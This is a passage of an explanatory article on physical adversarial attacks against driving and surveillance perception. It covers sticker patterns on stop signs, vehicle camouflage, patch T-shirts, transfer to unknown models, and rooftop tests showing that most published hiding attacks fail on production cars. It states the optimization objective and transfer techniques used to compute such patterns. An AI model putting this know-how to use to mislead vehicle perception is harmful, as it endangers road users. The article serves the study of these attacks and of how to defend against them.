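# How Altered Signs, Roads and Objects Mislead Deployed Machine Perception

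## From a street scene to a machine's decision

Machine perception is the use of sensors and software to work out what a scene contains. Cars rely on it to find lanes, signs and pedestrians, and surveillance systems rely on it to find people and number plates. These machines act on a description of their surroundings, which people change when they put stickers on signs, paint walls, dig up streets or hang billboards. Some people do this to mislead a machine, but others do it for unrelated reasons. Research on deliberate attacks on driving systems is fairly new. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), surveys 53 papers on attacks against the AI in driving software and on defenses for it, the earliest from 2017.

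In a road vehicle, the perception system (the sensors and their software) turns data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, into a list of objects, signs, lanes and free space. The planner uses that list to decide how the vehicle should move. A sticker on a sign can affect the brakes only by changing the list, and there are several steps between the sticker and the brakes.

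### A stop sign on its way to the brakes

A car approaching a stop sign at 25 mph with a camera recording 20 images a second travels a little over half a metre between images, so it collects about 73 of them between 45 metres and 4 metres from the sign. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the geometry with the simplest camera model, L/D = s/f, where L is the width of the sign, D its distance, f the focal length and s the width of its image. Halving the distance therefore doubles the width of the image, and the number of images showing the sign at size s falls off as 1/s². Most of the approach yields small images of the sign, and only the last moments yield large ones. Anything on the face of the sign or in front of it changes these images, but fine detail in a sticker disappears at long range, where a handful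 of pixels covers the whole sign. An obstruction can hide the sign altogether, and the *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* chapter of Tesla's owner's manual warns of trees, large vehicles, steep hills and sharp curves.

A detector, usually a neural network, then processes each image. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes its output for each object as a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score. The software keeps a detection only if the score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would keep a clean sign that scores 0.9 but drop a stickered sign that scores 0.45. A few square centimetres of vinyl may be enough to lower a score from 0.55 to 0.45. Engineers can lower the threshold to recover signs with low scores, but the software will then accept more false detections.

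At this step, a hiding attack makes a real sign or object go undetected, and an appearing attack makes the system detect one that is not there. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Seeing isn't Believing* that a hiding attack has to push either the confidence that the box contains an object or the probability of the particular class below its threshold. An alteration can also leave the box in place and change only the label, as when tape turns one digit of a speed limit into another.

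One bad image should not make a car brake, or fail to brake, so a tracker links detections from image to image. It opens a track for an object after H consecutive detections and deletes the track after R consecutive misses. For H and R, Wang and colleagues took values of 4 and 6 from Baidu's Apollo driving software, 3 and 5 from the open-source Autoware.AI, and 4 and 40 from a research paper. With these values, a false sign gets a track after fooling the detector in three or four consecutive images. Removing a sign that already has a track takes longer, because the alteration must defeat the detector in R consecutive images. If R is 40, a car processing 20 images a second at 35 mph travels about 31 metres in that time. An alteration can also keep a track from forming by preventing H consecutive detections. Some production cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past its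 position, a design known as spatial memorization.

The vehicle then compares what it has detected with its other information. The robotaxi company Waymo (2020) describes maps that store stop signs, lanes and crosswalks, and software that checks live sensor data against the map to detect changes. If the map contains a sign that the camera has missed, the car may still stop for it. According to Tesla's manual, the feature relies mainly on cameras, though recent map data makes it more accurate, and even the newest maps lack some signs.

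Combining sensors that measure different properties of a scene is called sensor fusion. Lidar measures shape, so it can help establish that a "stop sign" in the camera image is a reflection in a storefront or an advertisement on the back of a bus (Waymo, 2021). It should help much less against a sticker on a real sign, because the sticker changes the print but not the shape of the metal plate. A fake sign on a real post would also pass the shape test. It will be missing from the map, but so will a genuine temporary stop sign, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists among the things the onboard computer has to handle live.

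The planner now has to stop the car within the remaining distance. A car at speed v that slows at a steady rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 35 mph, that is about 36 metres at 3.4 m/s² and about 20 metres at 6 m/s², the rates Wang and colleagues used for safe and maximum deceleration. If the detector first picks up the sign within the minimum braking distance, the car cannot stop before the line. Very far away, the detector would miss even an unaltered sign. An alteration matters between these two distances, so a pattern that works only at five metres has almost no effect on whether the car stops.

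Waymo's vehicles also have a separate validation layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. This layer can reject a path that risks a collision. It would presumably catch a missed stop sign only if the sign still appeared elsewhere in the data, such as in the map.

Control software turns the accepted plan into brake commands. No paint or sticker acts on this step directly, but an earlier error can become visible here. A Tesla with the stop-sign feature engaged shows a red line on its display at the planned stopping point and slows down, but if no red line appears, the car does not slow.

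These steps are functions and need not be separate programs in current vehicles. In 2022, Shen and colleagues reported that industry mostly built modular systems and used end-to-end networks, which learn the whole path from sensor data to driving decision, only for demonstration. Tesla, Wayve and Waymo have all since moved to end-to-end training, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo has still kept distinct components. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text together) for rare and complicated scenes, and a decoder that uses both to predict other road users' movements and generate a path. The system still produces explicit objects and road features that other software can check.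 In a network without such outputs, nobody can point to the score that fell below the threshold. The braking arithmetic is the same in either case, so an alteration still has to work early enough in the approach to change where the car stops.

### Who catches the error

The outcome of a perception error depends on whether a person is supposed to be watching. PAVE's educational handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reproduces a chart from the engineering body SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the human is driving and must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals. At level 3, the human must take over when the feature requests it. At levels 4 and 5, the human never has to take over.

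Driver assistance is automation that a human driver must supervise, such as lane keeping. Here the term also covers products that only display a speed limit, although SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes systems that only inform or warn, since they automate none of the driving. A driverless vehicle, such as a robotaxi, drives without a person inside who is responsible for the driving.

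With driver assistance, the driver has to catch the system's errors. Tesla's manual repeatedly states that the driver decides whether to stop, and warns that the car may not respond to an intersection or may slow for a wrongly detected sign. Tesla's *About Self-Driving* adds that a cabin camera monitors whether the driver is paying attention. Missed signs are harder to catch than false detections. The driver feels the car slow for a sign that does not exist, but when the car misses a real sign, the driver has to notice that it isn't slowing while there is still room to brake.

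Nobody inside a robotaxi has that job, so the map, the other sensors and the validation layer have to do most of it, with remote staff behind them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff answer requests from the driving software, which can reject their advice, and do not monitor vehicles continuously. About 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Waymo told US senator Ed Markey that it had never used remote driving on the road, as The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported; some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but had done so only in training. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, similarly said in replies collected by Markey's office that its specialists supply human context, for example about an unusual road closure,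 and do not operate the truck.

This arrangement suits some alterations better than others. The software may well send a request when a street is blocked, but probably not when a stop sign is missing from the list, because the remaining data are consistent with an ordinary road. Level 3 has the same weakness, since the driver may look away until the car issues a request. Senator Markey's office argues that vehicles with nobody on board need far more rigorous remote safeguards than vehicles with a human backup at the wheel. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Koopman (2026) argues that the robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. That standard is sensible for altered scenes too, but the remote assistant can help only with errors that trigger a request.

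### Three kinds of alteration

An optimized pattern is a printed or painted design computed to make a model err. Researchers also call it an adversarial patch when it covers only part of a surface. The usual example is a set of printed stickers on a real stop sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) considers this design among others.

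Improvised interference is also deliberate, but it uses only ordinary means and no computation, as when someone puts a traffic cone on the hood of a driverless taxi.

An incidental alteration is one that misleads a machine without anyone intending it to. Hundreds of mannequins stand outside the shops in the Fashion District of Los Angeles, and Waymo notes in an account of its mapping work that they could be mistaken for pedestrians about to cross.

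Breaking into a vehicle's software, or beaming lasers, radio waves or other signals into its sensors, is a separate subject. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) covers part of it.

The sorting is based on people's intentions and methods, not on the effect. Someone may put a sticker on a stop sign as street art. If the sticker lowers the detector's score far enough, the sign will be missing from the car's list of detected objects, just as it would be after a computed attack. An attacker may also spend days computing a pattern that has no effect. Police and courts have reason to care about the maker's purpose, but an engineer repairing the system has much less, because the detector processes the same pixels whoever put them there. No one can determine the purpose from the error alone, because street art and sabotage can produce the same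 log entry for a missed stop sign.

### How researchers describe an attack

The terms "hiding" and "appearing" describe an attack's effect, while other terms describe what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST calls everything in between gray-box. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and researchers study them mainly to learn how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary.

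The black-box case is the realistic one for cars on sale, because manufacturers do not publish their sign-reading software. An attacker can instead compute a pattern on a publicly available model and hope that it also works on the model in the car. A pattern that works on a model other than the one it was computed on is said to transfer.

An attack's success can mean two things, and confusing them causes problems. Frame-level success is the share of single camera images in which the model errs. System-level success means the whole product shows or does the wrong thing when it matters. For a car that brakes by itself, the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues counts a violation when the car passes the stop line. For a car that only displays signs, the 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues counts a hiding attack as successful if the display fails to show the sign when the driver needs it.

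A pattern can score high on the frame-level measure and low on the other. If it defeats the detector in 90 percent of images and each image is an independent draw, the chance that six given images in a row all fail is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. For forty in a row, it is about 1.5 percent. In practice, neighbouring images look alike and errors cluster, so the true figures will differ. Shen and colleagues also point out that a missed object may make no difference to emergency braking if it is still far away.

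## Printed patterns computed to fool a detector

Engineers train a neural network by showing it images and adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs are right. An attacker computes an optimized pattern by adjusting the image instead of the weights. A computer works out how a tiny change in each pixel would change the model's output (the gradient), shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attacker, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The attacker then prints the result. The computation does not require unusual hardware. Zhao and colleagues computed each of their stop-sign patterns in about half an hour on a machine with one graphics card.

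### The objective

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, set out the problem in a form that later methods have largely kept. The computer looks for the pattern δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(δ) + E[ J( f(x + T(M·δ)), y* ) ]

The last term makes the pattern fool the model. Here x is a photograph of the sign, f is the model, and y* is the answer the attacker wants, for example "speed limit 45" for a stop sign. The loss J gets smaller as the model's answer gets closer to y*. The mask M is a grid with ones where the stickers will go and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by it removes any change outside the stickers, since an attacker can't alter the background. T rotates, shifts and scales the pattern to fit the sign as it appears in each photograph. E is the average over many photographs.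 Eykholt and colleagues took some at different distances, angles and light levels, and made more by cropping, brightening and distorting them.

The other two terms keep the pattern practical. ‖M·δ‖ measures how far the pattern departs from the clean sign, and λ sets the weight of that departure, so a large λ gives a fainter pattern and usually a weaker attack. NPS is the non-printability score. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances to all the colours a printer can produce, then adds up the products. A printable colour contributes nothing, because one of its distances is zero. Zhao and colleagues dealt with the same problem by capping the saturation, because they had noticed that printers reproduce dull colours more faithfully.

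A hiding attack needs a different J because it has no target label. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) used 1/(1−P), where P is the detector's probability that a box contains an object. This equals 1 when P is 0 and 10 when P is 0.9, and it grows without limit as P approaches 1, so the optimization gives the most weight to boxes with the highest P.

Without the average, the pattern would be fitted to one photograph and would tend to depend on accidents of that photograph, such as its exact brightness or the way an edge falls on the pixel grid. Because fine detail is lost at long range, many recent methods also add a smoothness term that penalizes sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this term from their car camouflage, and its success in simulation against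 one group of detectors fell from 82 to 68 percent.

### Graffiti on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues gave their mask the shape of graffiti because people expect graffiti on signs and ignore it. To place the stickers, they first computed a pattern that could cover the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places. They then put the stickers in those places and recomputed the pattern.

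The main target was LISA-CNN, a classifier the team had built. It had three convolutional layers and one other layer, chose between 17 types of American sign, and was right on 91 percent of its test images. In the stationary tests, the team photographed a real stop sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. When the sign had stickers resembling abstract art, the classifier labeled it "speed limit 45" from all 15 positions. With stickers spelling "LOVE" and "HATE", it did so from 10, and the five positions where the attack failed were all 10 feet away or closer. For the drive-by test, the team filmed the sign with the art stickers, using a smartphone in a car that started about 250 feet away and went no faster than 20 mph. The classifier gave the label the attacker wanted in 84.8 percent of the sampled frames. A second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, trained mostly on German signs, gave the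 label the attacker wanted in 80 percent of the stationary positions and 87.5 percent of the drive-by frames.

Neither classifier was part of a car, although these figures are often quoted as if they described cars. Both were small academic models whose weights the team knew. The team also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had during the optimization. With a partly random crop, LISA-CNN misclassified the sign 90 percent of the time but gave the attacker's label only 70 percent of the time. The distances were also short. Forty feet is about 12 metres, and a car at 35 mph needs 20 metres to stop even when it brakes hard.

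### From classifiers to detectors

A classifier must label whatever it receives, but the detector in a car has to find the sign first, which gives it many more chances to be right. From a 640-by-640-pixel image, the detector YOLOv5 produces 25,200 candidate boxes, and an attack that hides a sign has to suppress every box that fits it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), by Lu and colleagues, reported that patterns made for classifiers did not work on two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

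By 2019, Zhao and colleagues had fooled newer versions of both detectors with stickers covering 20 to 25 percent of a real stop sign. They made three changes to the optimization. For hiding attacks, they added a term that disturbs the detector's intermediate layers as well as its final output. They also pasted the simulated sign into plausible street scenes found with a search engine, instead of random backgrounds. For appearing attacks, they nested one pattern inside another, so that the centre works at short range and the whole poster works at long range.

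The street scenes helped most, raising outdoor success against YOLOv3 from 31 to 53 percent of frames, and the intermediate-layer term brought it to 60. These detectors evidently use context, so indoor demonstrations overstate how well a pattern works at a junction. The same kind of pattern hid a sign in 92 percent of frames indoors, where a stop sign is out of place, and removing the pole raised outdoor success from 53 to 77 percent.

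In a driving test at up to 30 km/h, with a phone filming from 25 metres away until the car had passed, the hiding stickers worked in 60 to 75 percent of frames and the appearing posters in 63 to 81 percent. Hiding worked better far away, averaging 89 percent at 20 to 25 metres against 70 percent at 10 to 15, because a distant sign covers few pixels and its detection is easily disrupted. The posters worked best within 10 metres, because a false sign needs visible detail. This difference favours the hiding attack, since the decision to brake comes early in the approach. Successful frames also clustered together. Outdoors, most of the hiding designs that fooled YOLOv3 in at least a little over half of all frames reached 93 percent or more in their best run of 100 consecutive frames. At 30 frames a second, such a run is long enough to defeat most trackers.

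Jia and colleagues attacked a YOLOv5 detector trained on Chinese signs. They added blur and loss of resolution to the simulated conditions to imitate a camera in a moving car. They then filmed their signs from within 30 metres, in a car travelling at 20 to 30 km/h. The detector missed an altered 40 km/h sign in 96 percent of frames, and it read a 40 km/h sign altered for that purpose as 60 km/h in 93 percent. It detected a poster computed to look like a 5 km/h sign as that sign in 60 percent. They reported that a 2021 production car failed to display the altered 40 km/h sign.

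Small classifiers are still popular targets, perhaps because they are easy to attack. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patches that follow the edge of a sign and succeed in close to 80 percent of physical tests against GTSRB-CNN when the attacker knows the model. The signs were printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real ones. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two printed bars made with Eykholt and colleagues' method covered about 19 percent of a real 35 mph sign. Four newer classifiers, each tested at four distances, misread it in 10 of 16 cases. The longest distance was 4.58 metres, when a car has almost passed the sign.

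### Patches on people

Road users can also carry these patterns. Thys and colleagues used a printed patch to hide people from a YOLO detector. Xu and colleagues later put a patch on a T-shirt, simulating how cloth deforms as the wearer walks. Others have used such clothing against surveillance cameras. For a car, the worry is failing to detect a pedestrian, and the usual measure of success can be misleading here.

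That measure is mean average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects, reports false ones or draws its boxes badly. A box normally counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box by at least half of the area the two cover together. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, point out that a patch can drive the score almost to zero without hiding anyone. The detector may break one pedestrian into several small boxes, or box only the upper body, and a car would still brake for either. They count a person as hidden only if no box touches that person. Under this rule, patches they computed on one detector and tested on others succeeded in at most 52 percent of images. Even that figure is generous for crowded images, which count as successes if a single person vanishes. They also found that patches computed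 on small images of around 600 pixels did poorly on the larger images from driving cameras.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, report their main results as precision scores and compare their patch with a plain grey one of the same size. On a standard image collection, SSD, a detector they had not used to compute the patch, scored 57 percent precision with the grey patch and 32 percent with theirs. The difference is due to the pattern rather than to obstruction. They also photographed printed patches on cars and people in real scenes. The detector missed some of the cars and people, but they gave no physical success rate.

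### Camouflage for whole vehicles

A flat patch disappears from view when the camera moves around the car, so researchers have begun painting the whole body. They use a differentiable renderer, a program that draws the painted car from any angle and calculates how each point of the paint affects the picture. They can then compute the gradient of the detector's output with respect to the paint.

Liu and colleagues computed such a camouflage on four detectors at once, using scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. They then printed it on matte film and stuck it to a 1:18 scale model car. The camouflage succeeded in 66 percent of tests against the four detectors used in the computation, 73 percent against convolutional networks, and 71 percent against vision transformers, a newer type of model. These rates were 9 to 11 percentage points lower than in simulation. A test counted as a success if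 the detector's confidence fell below 50 percent, so a system with a lower threshold would still detect some of the cars counted as hidden. Jia and colleagues used a threshold of 25 percent.

By the camera formula L/D = s/f, a one-eighteenth scale model car one metre away fills as many pixels as the real car at 18 metres. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether the pattern survives printing, curved bodywork, real light and a real lens. It does not test how a full-size wrap behaves with seams, door gaps, dirt and reflections, or what happens as another car approaches at speed. It is also hard to place a model car in a street of matching scale, which matters because Zhao and colleagues' indoor and outdoor results suggest that the surroundings could change the success rate considerably.

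Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, did wrap a full-size Audi. Their targets were also closer to current driving systems. These models merge images from six cameras into one overhead map of the surroundings. To hide the car, the team rendered each simulated scene with and without it, then adjusted the paint to make the two maps as similar as possible. The car affects only about 3 percent of the map, and camouflage optimized by comparing whole maps had almost no effect. Comparing only the area around the car produced camouflage that lowered the simulated detection score of the main target, BEVFormer-base, from 0.618 to 0.191.

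On the real Audi, the camouflage defeated BEVFormer-base in 49.6 percent of the cases in which the model had detected the car in normal paint. For three other models, the rate averaged 51.2 percent and ranged from 42 to 64. An earlier camouflage designed against single-camera detectors defeated the same four models in 29 to 43 percent of such cases. Cao and colleagues' objection applies here, because a badly placed box counted as a miss, so the share of cases in which the model missed the car entirely is probably lower. The models also used only cameras, and paint does not change the shape that lidar measures.

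### Patterns from image generators

Computed patterns often look like coloured noise, which would attract attention on a billboard. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a text-to-image model to make patterns that look more like logos or street art. The model turns random noise into a picture step by step, following a written prompt, and the attacker steers it towards pictures that a detector identifies as a particular sign.

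A pattern meant to fool only the detector can easily end up looking like a real sign to people too. An earlier generator method often left the word "STOP" legible in the picture, and 68 percent of participants in a user study took its output for real traffic signs. Ma and colleagues added terms that suppress such features. They also let the attacker supply a reference image, because the generator alone did badly with signs rare in its training data. Its success rate was 82 percent for stop signs but 15 percent for Chinese speed limit signs.

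Across distances, angles, lighting and sign types, Ma and colleagues' printed images caused a false sign detection in 83.3 percent of physical tests, compared with 15.3 percent for the earlier generator method. The images triggered needless emergency stops every time in a driving simulation, and Ma and colleagues report 97 percent success on the sign readers of two production brands. They also report a success rate 4.9 times that of Zhao and colleagues' posters. Those posters had worked in 63 to 81 percent of frames in Zhao and colleagues' own driving test, so success rates evidently depend as much on the test as on the pattern.

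### Pedestrians who share a pattern

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put half on each of two pedestrians' T-shirts, so that the halves lined up when seen from an approaching car. They tested it in the CARLA driving simulator, where the car was driven by Simlingo, a program that interprets the camera image with a language model. The car never stopped for one pedestrian wearing the whole picture, or for two standing still. When the pair walked alongside and stayed in view, the car came to a full stop in 5 of 10 runs.

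The controls weaken the result considerably. The walking pair stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs with an ordinary camellia on their shirts and in 1 of 10 with plain shirts. The altered flower stopped it in 5 of 10, but both differences could easily be due to chance. On YOLOv5, the model used to compute the pattern, the altered flower passed for a stop sign in 33 percent of test images and the ordinary flower in under 1 percent. Simlingo, the model that drove the car, reported about 22 stop signs per run with the altered flower and 23 with the ordinary one. The computed changes therefore made no visible difference to Simlingo, which seems to have reacted mainly to a large red shape that stayed in view.

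### Without the target model

Transfer is the hard step because the gradient comes from one particular model, the surrogate that stands in for the target. An attacker who follows that gradient gets a pattern that exploits whatever changes the surrogate's score, including quirks that no other model shares. The attacker can't detect this from the surrogate's score, which keeps improving whether or not the pattern will transfer.

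How well an attack transfers to other detectors depends on the model used to compute it and on the attacker's goal. Outdoors, Zhao and colleagues' hiding stickers worked on other detectors in 58 to 78 percent of frames when computed on Faster R-CNN, but mostly in under 20 percent when computed on YOLOv3. In Jia and colleagues' tests on four other detectors, hiding a sign succeeded in 71 to 98 percent of frames, but making a 40 sign read as 60 succeeded in 59 percent at best and never worked on one of the detectors. This gap between the two goals is to be expected, because hiding only requires disrupting the correct answer, which different models base on similar features, while producing a particular wrong answer requires knowing where each model's decision boundaries lie.

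The usual way to make a pattern work on other detectors is to optimize it against several models at once, but Liu and colleagues note that two detectors may require opposite changes to a car's door and similar changes to its roof. They got poor transfer from a pair of closely related detectors and better results from dissimilar ones. Going from two models to four helped, but a fifth added almost nothing. Attacking the intermediate layers also helps, because models with different final stages often compute similar features in those layers. When Liu and colleagues left out this part of the attack, success in simulation fell by 13 to 15 points on detectors that had not been used to compute the pattern.

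Published transfer rates probably still overstate an attacker's chances against a deployed car. Jia and colleagues trained all their detectors on the same images, and one of the three "unseen" models in Lyu and colleagues' physical test was a smaller version of the one they had attacked. A manufacturer's model has its own training data and camera, and its detections go to a tracker. Eykholt and colleagues suggested that an attacker could reconstruct a close copy of the model by reverse engineering, but they did not try it. Someone who only owns the car can print a pattern, drive past it and check whether the dashboard shows the speed limit, but can't tell how close a failed pattern came to working.

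## Why most laboratory patterns fail on production cars

In a 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues tested published patterns by printing them, driving production cars past them and watching the dashboard. Only two earlier papers on printed sign attacks had included a production car, and each had used a single model. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best sellers in the United States.

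### Thirty combinations on a rooftop

Wang and colleagues picked three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests, by Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues. None of the groups had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the designers' advice. With the original detectors and distances, the rebuilt attacks succeeded in 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 percent of frames, compared with 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 percent in the original papers. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the results on production cars.

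The team computed each of the three attacks on two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for both a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. One of the cars could display only stop signs, two could display only speed limits, and one could display both, which gave five pairings of car and sign and 30 combinations to test. The team tested each combination three times on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign and driving past it at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the stop sign before passing it, or did not display the speed limit as it passed the sign, because these cars show a new limit only from that point on. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

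Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three runs, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. One used Eykholt and colleagues' method computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other used Zhao and colleagues' method computed on YOLOv5. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6 percent for transfer to other models.

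The earlier transfer rates poorly predicted which attack would work. Eykholt and colleagues' method fooled one car every time despite having the lowest rate, 18.9 percent. Jia and colleagues' method failed in all ten of its combinations, although it had the highest rate, 89.8 percent, and had already fooled a production car in their own test. The car with the vulnerable stop-sign function read every altered speed limit sign correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that its manufacturer may have tuned detection differently for different signs, but they could not inspect the software to check. The cars can't have used a map to resist the attacks, since no map would list a temporary sign on a parking roof.

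### Signs that a car remembers

While looking for a reason, Wang and colleagues unexpectedly found spatial memorization. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and drove past the spot 20, 40 or 60 seconds later. In every run, even after a full minute, three of the four cars displayed the speed limit as they passed the empty spot, or kept the stop sign on the display until they had passed it. An ordinary tracker keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most, so these cars must store the sign's position and discard it only after passing it.

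If a car stores a sign after detecting it for a single second, an attack that hides a real sign has to work during the car's whole approach. An attack that makes a false sign appear only needs to work for one second.

The fourth car, which displayed only stop signs, no longer retained the sign by the 20-second test. No attack worked on this car, and the only car that any attack worked on does have the memory. Memory therefore cannot explain all the failures, and some of the patterns presumably had little effect on the cars' detectors. On the three cars with memory, a failed run could mean that the pattern did nothing, or that it hid the sign for most of the approach and then lapsed for a second.

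### Scoring a whole approach

Suppose a car has n separate chances to memorize a sign during an approach, and an attack works at each one with probability p, independently of the others. A hiding attack must work every time, so it succeeds with probability pⁿ, while an appearing attack needs to work only once, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.9 and n = 10, the hiding attack succeeds in about 35 percent of approaches and the appearing attack in practically all of them.

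Treating the ten moments as independent is unrealistic, because they share the same print, light and camera. If they were fully dependent, an attack would either work at all ten or fail at all ten, and both kinds of attack would succeed in 90 percent of approaches. A real hiding attack with these numbers would probably succeed between 35 and 90 percent of the time. In the rooftop results, each combination produced either three successes or three failures, which may indicate strong dependence.

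Published tests usually report success by distance, so Wang and colleagues wrote the same idea in a form that uses those figures:

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/nvt)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/nvt)

SysHA is the estimated system-level success of a hiding attack, and SysAA that of an appearing attack. The detector first picks up a clean sign at distance d, and n is now the number of equal stretches that make up this distance. The attack works in a share fᵢ of the frames in stretch i. The car travels at speed v and needs at least a time t to memorize a sign, during which it covers vt metres. It therefore has d/vt chances to memorize the sign as it approaches, or d/nvt in each stretch, and the formulas multiply the probabilities over all these chances.

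Wang and colleagues illustrated the effect by splitting a car's approach into two halves. An attack that never works in the first half and always works in the second has an average success rate of 50 percent. It scores zero if it is meant to hide a sign, because the car memorizes the sign in the first half, but 100 percent if it is meant to make a false sign appear.

They then measured the three hiding attacks outdoors, each against a detector whose internals the attacker knew, and put the results into the formula.

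| Hiding attack | Average over 0 to 30 m | Weakest stretch | Estimated system-level success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

The stretches where the attacks are weakest lower the estimates of system-level success. Against six other detectors, the three attacks succeeded in an average of 39.1 percent of frames, but their estimated success at the system level averaged 12.6 percent. Wang and colleagues note that this is close to their rooftop results and take it as a sign that memory may be a major factor. This is weak evidence, because the car without the memory also resisted every attack. The estimates also come from multiplying probabilities as if they were independent, which understates the success of hiding attacks if errors cluster.

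The formula's results also depend heavily on t, the time the car needs to memorize a sign, and the parked-car test showed only that t is no more than one second. Wang and colleagues averaged the results over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. For Eykholt and colleagues' attack at 35 mph, the formula gives about 20 percent if t is one second and practically zero if t is a tenth of a second.

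Appearing attacks do far better by this measure. Against the detector used to compute them, Zhao and colleagues' appearing posters had an estimated system-level success rate of 87.6 percent, compared with 45.1 percent for their hiding stickers, although the stickers had worked in about three times as many frames. Against other detectors, the estimates were 64.2 percent for the posters and 12.4 percent for the stickers. Refinements that make a false sign work at more distances also add much less by this measure. Adding Zhao and colleagues' nested design to Eykholt and colleagues' method raised the average share of fooled frames by 22 points, but raised the system-level estimate only from 98.2 to 100 percent.

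The rooftop tests did not include driving past a poster designed for an appearing attack, so their low success rate applies only to hiding attacks. Ma and colleagues reported a 97 percent success rate for false signs on two production brands, which is at least consistent with the formulas.

### What the rooftop tests leave open

The low speed probably worked against the attacks. A car takes more than 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, but less than two at 35 mph. If memorizing a sign takes one second, the slow car has about 13 chances to memorize it and the fast one about two. The estimated 20 percent success rate of Eykholt and colleagues' attack at 35 mph drops to almost zero at 5 mph. Some attacks that failed on the roof might work at road speeds, though motion blur could also spoil the pattern. The two successes look more impressive because a car that memorizes signs approached for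 some 20 seconds without ever displaying the sign.

Three runs are also very few. An attack that works 63 percent of the time would still fail all three runs about 5 percent of the time, so three failures cannot rule out a success rate that high at 95 percent confidence. Likewise, three successes show only that the rate is above about 37 percent. Wang and colleagues reply that each run already contains many chances for the detector to err, and that 30 runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed. The failures are more convincing taken together. If each of the 28 combinations had a true success rate of 20 percent, the chance of no successes at all would be about 0.2 percent, even counting each combination's three runs as a single trial.

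The sample of cars is small, and the paper's claim that they represent at least 33.2 percent of sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023 is too generous. To protect the manufacturers, Wang and colleagues named five models but tested only four of them. The percentage includes all sales of all five brands and assumes every model of a brand reads signs in the same way. Every run took place in bright sun between one and four in the afternoon, so the tests don't show how the cars would perform at dusk or in rain. The attacks date from 2022 or earlier, and newer patterns, computed on several detectors at once, might transfer better.

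### From a missed sign to a missed stop

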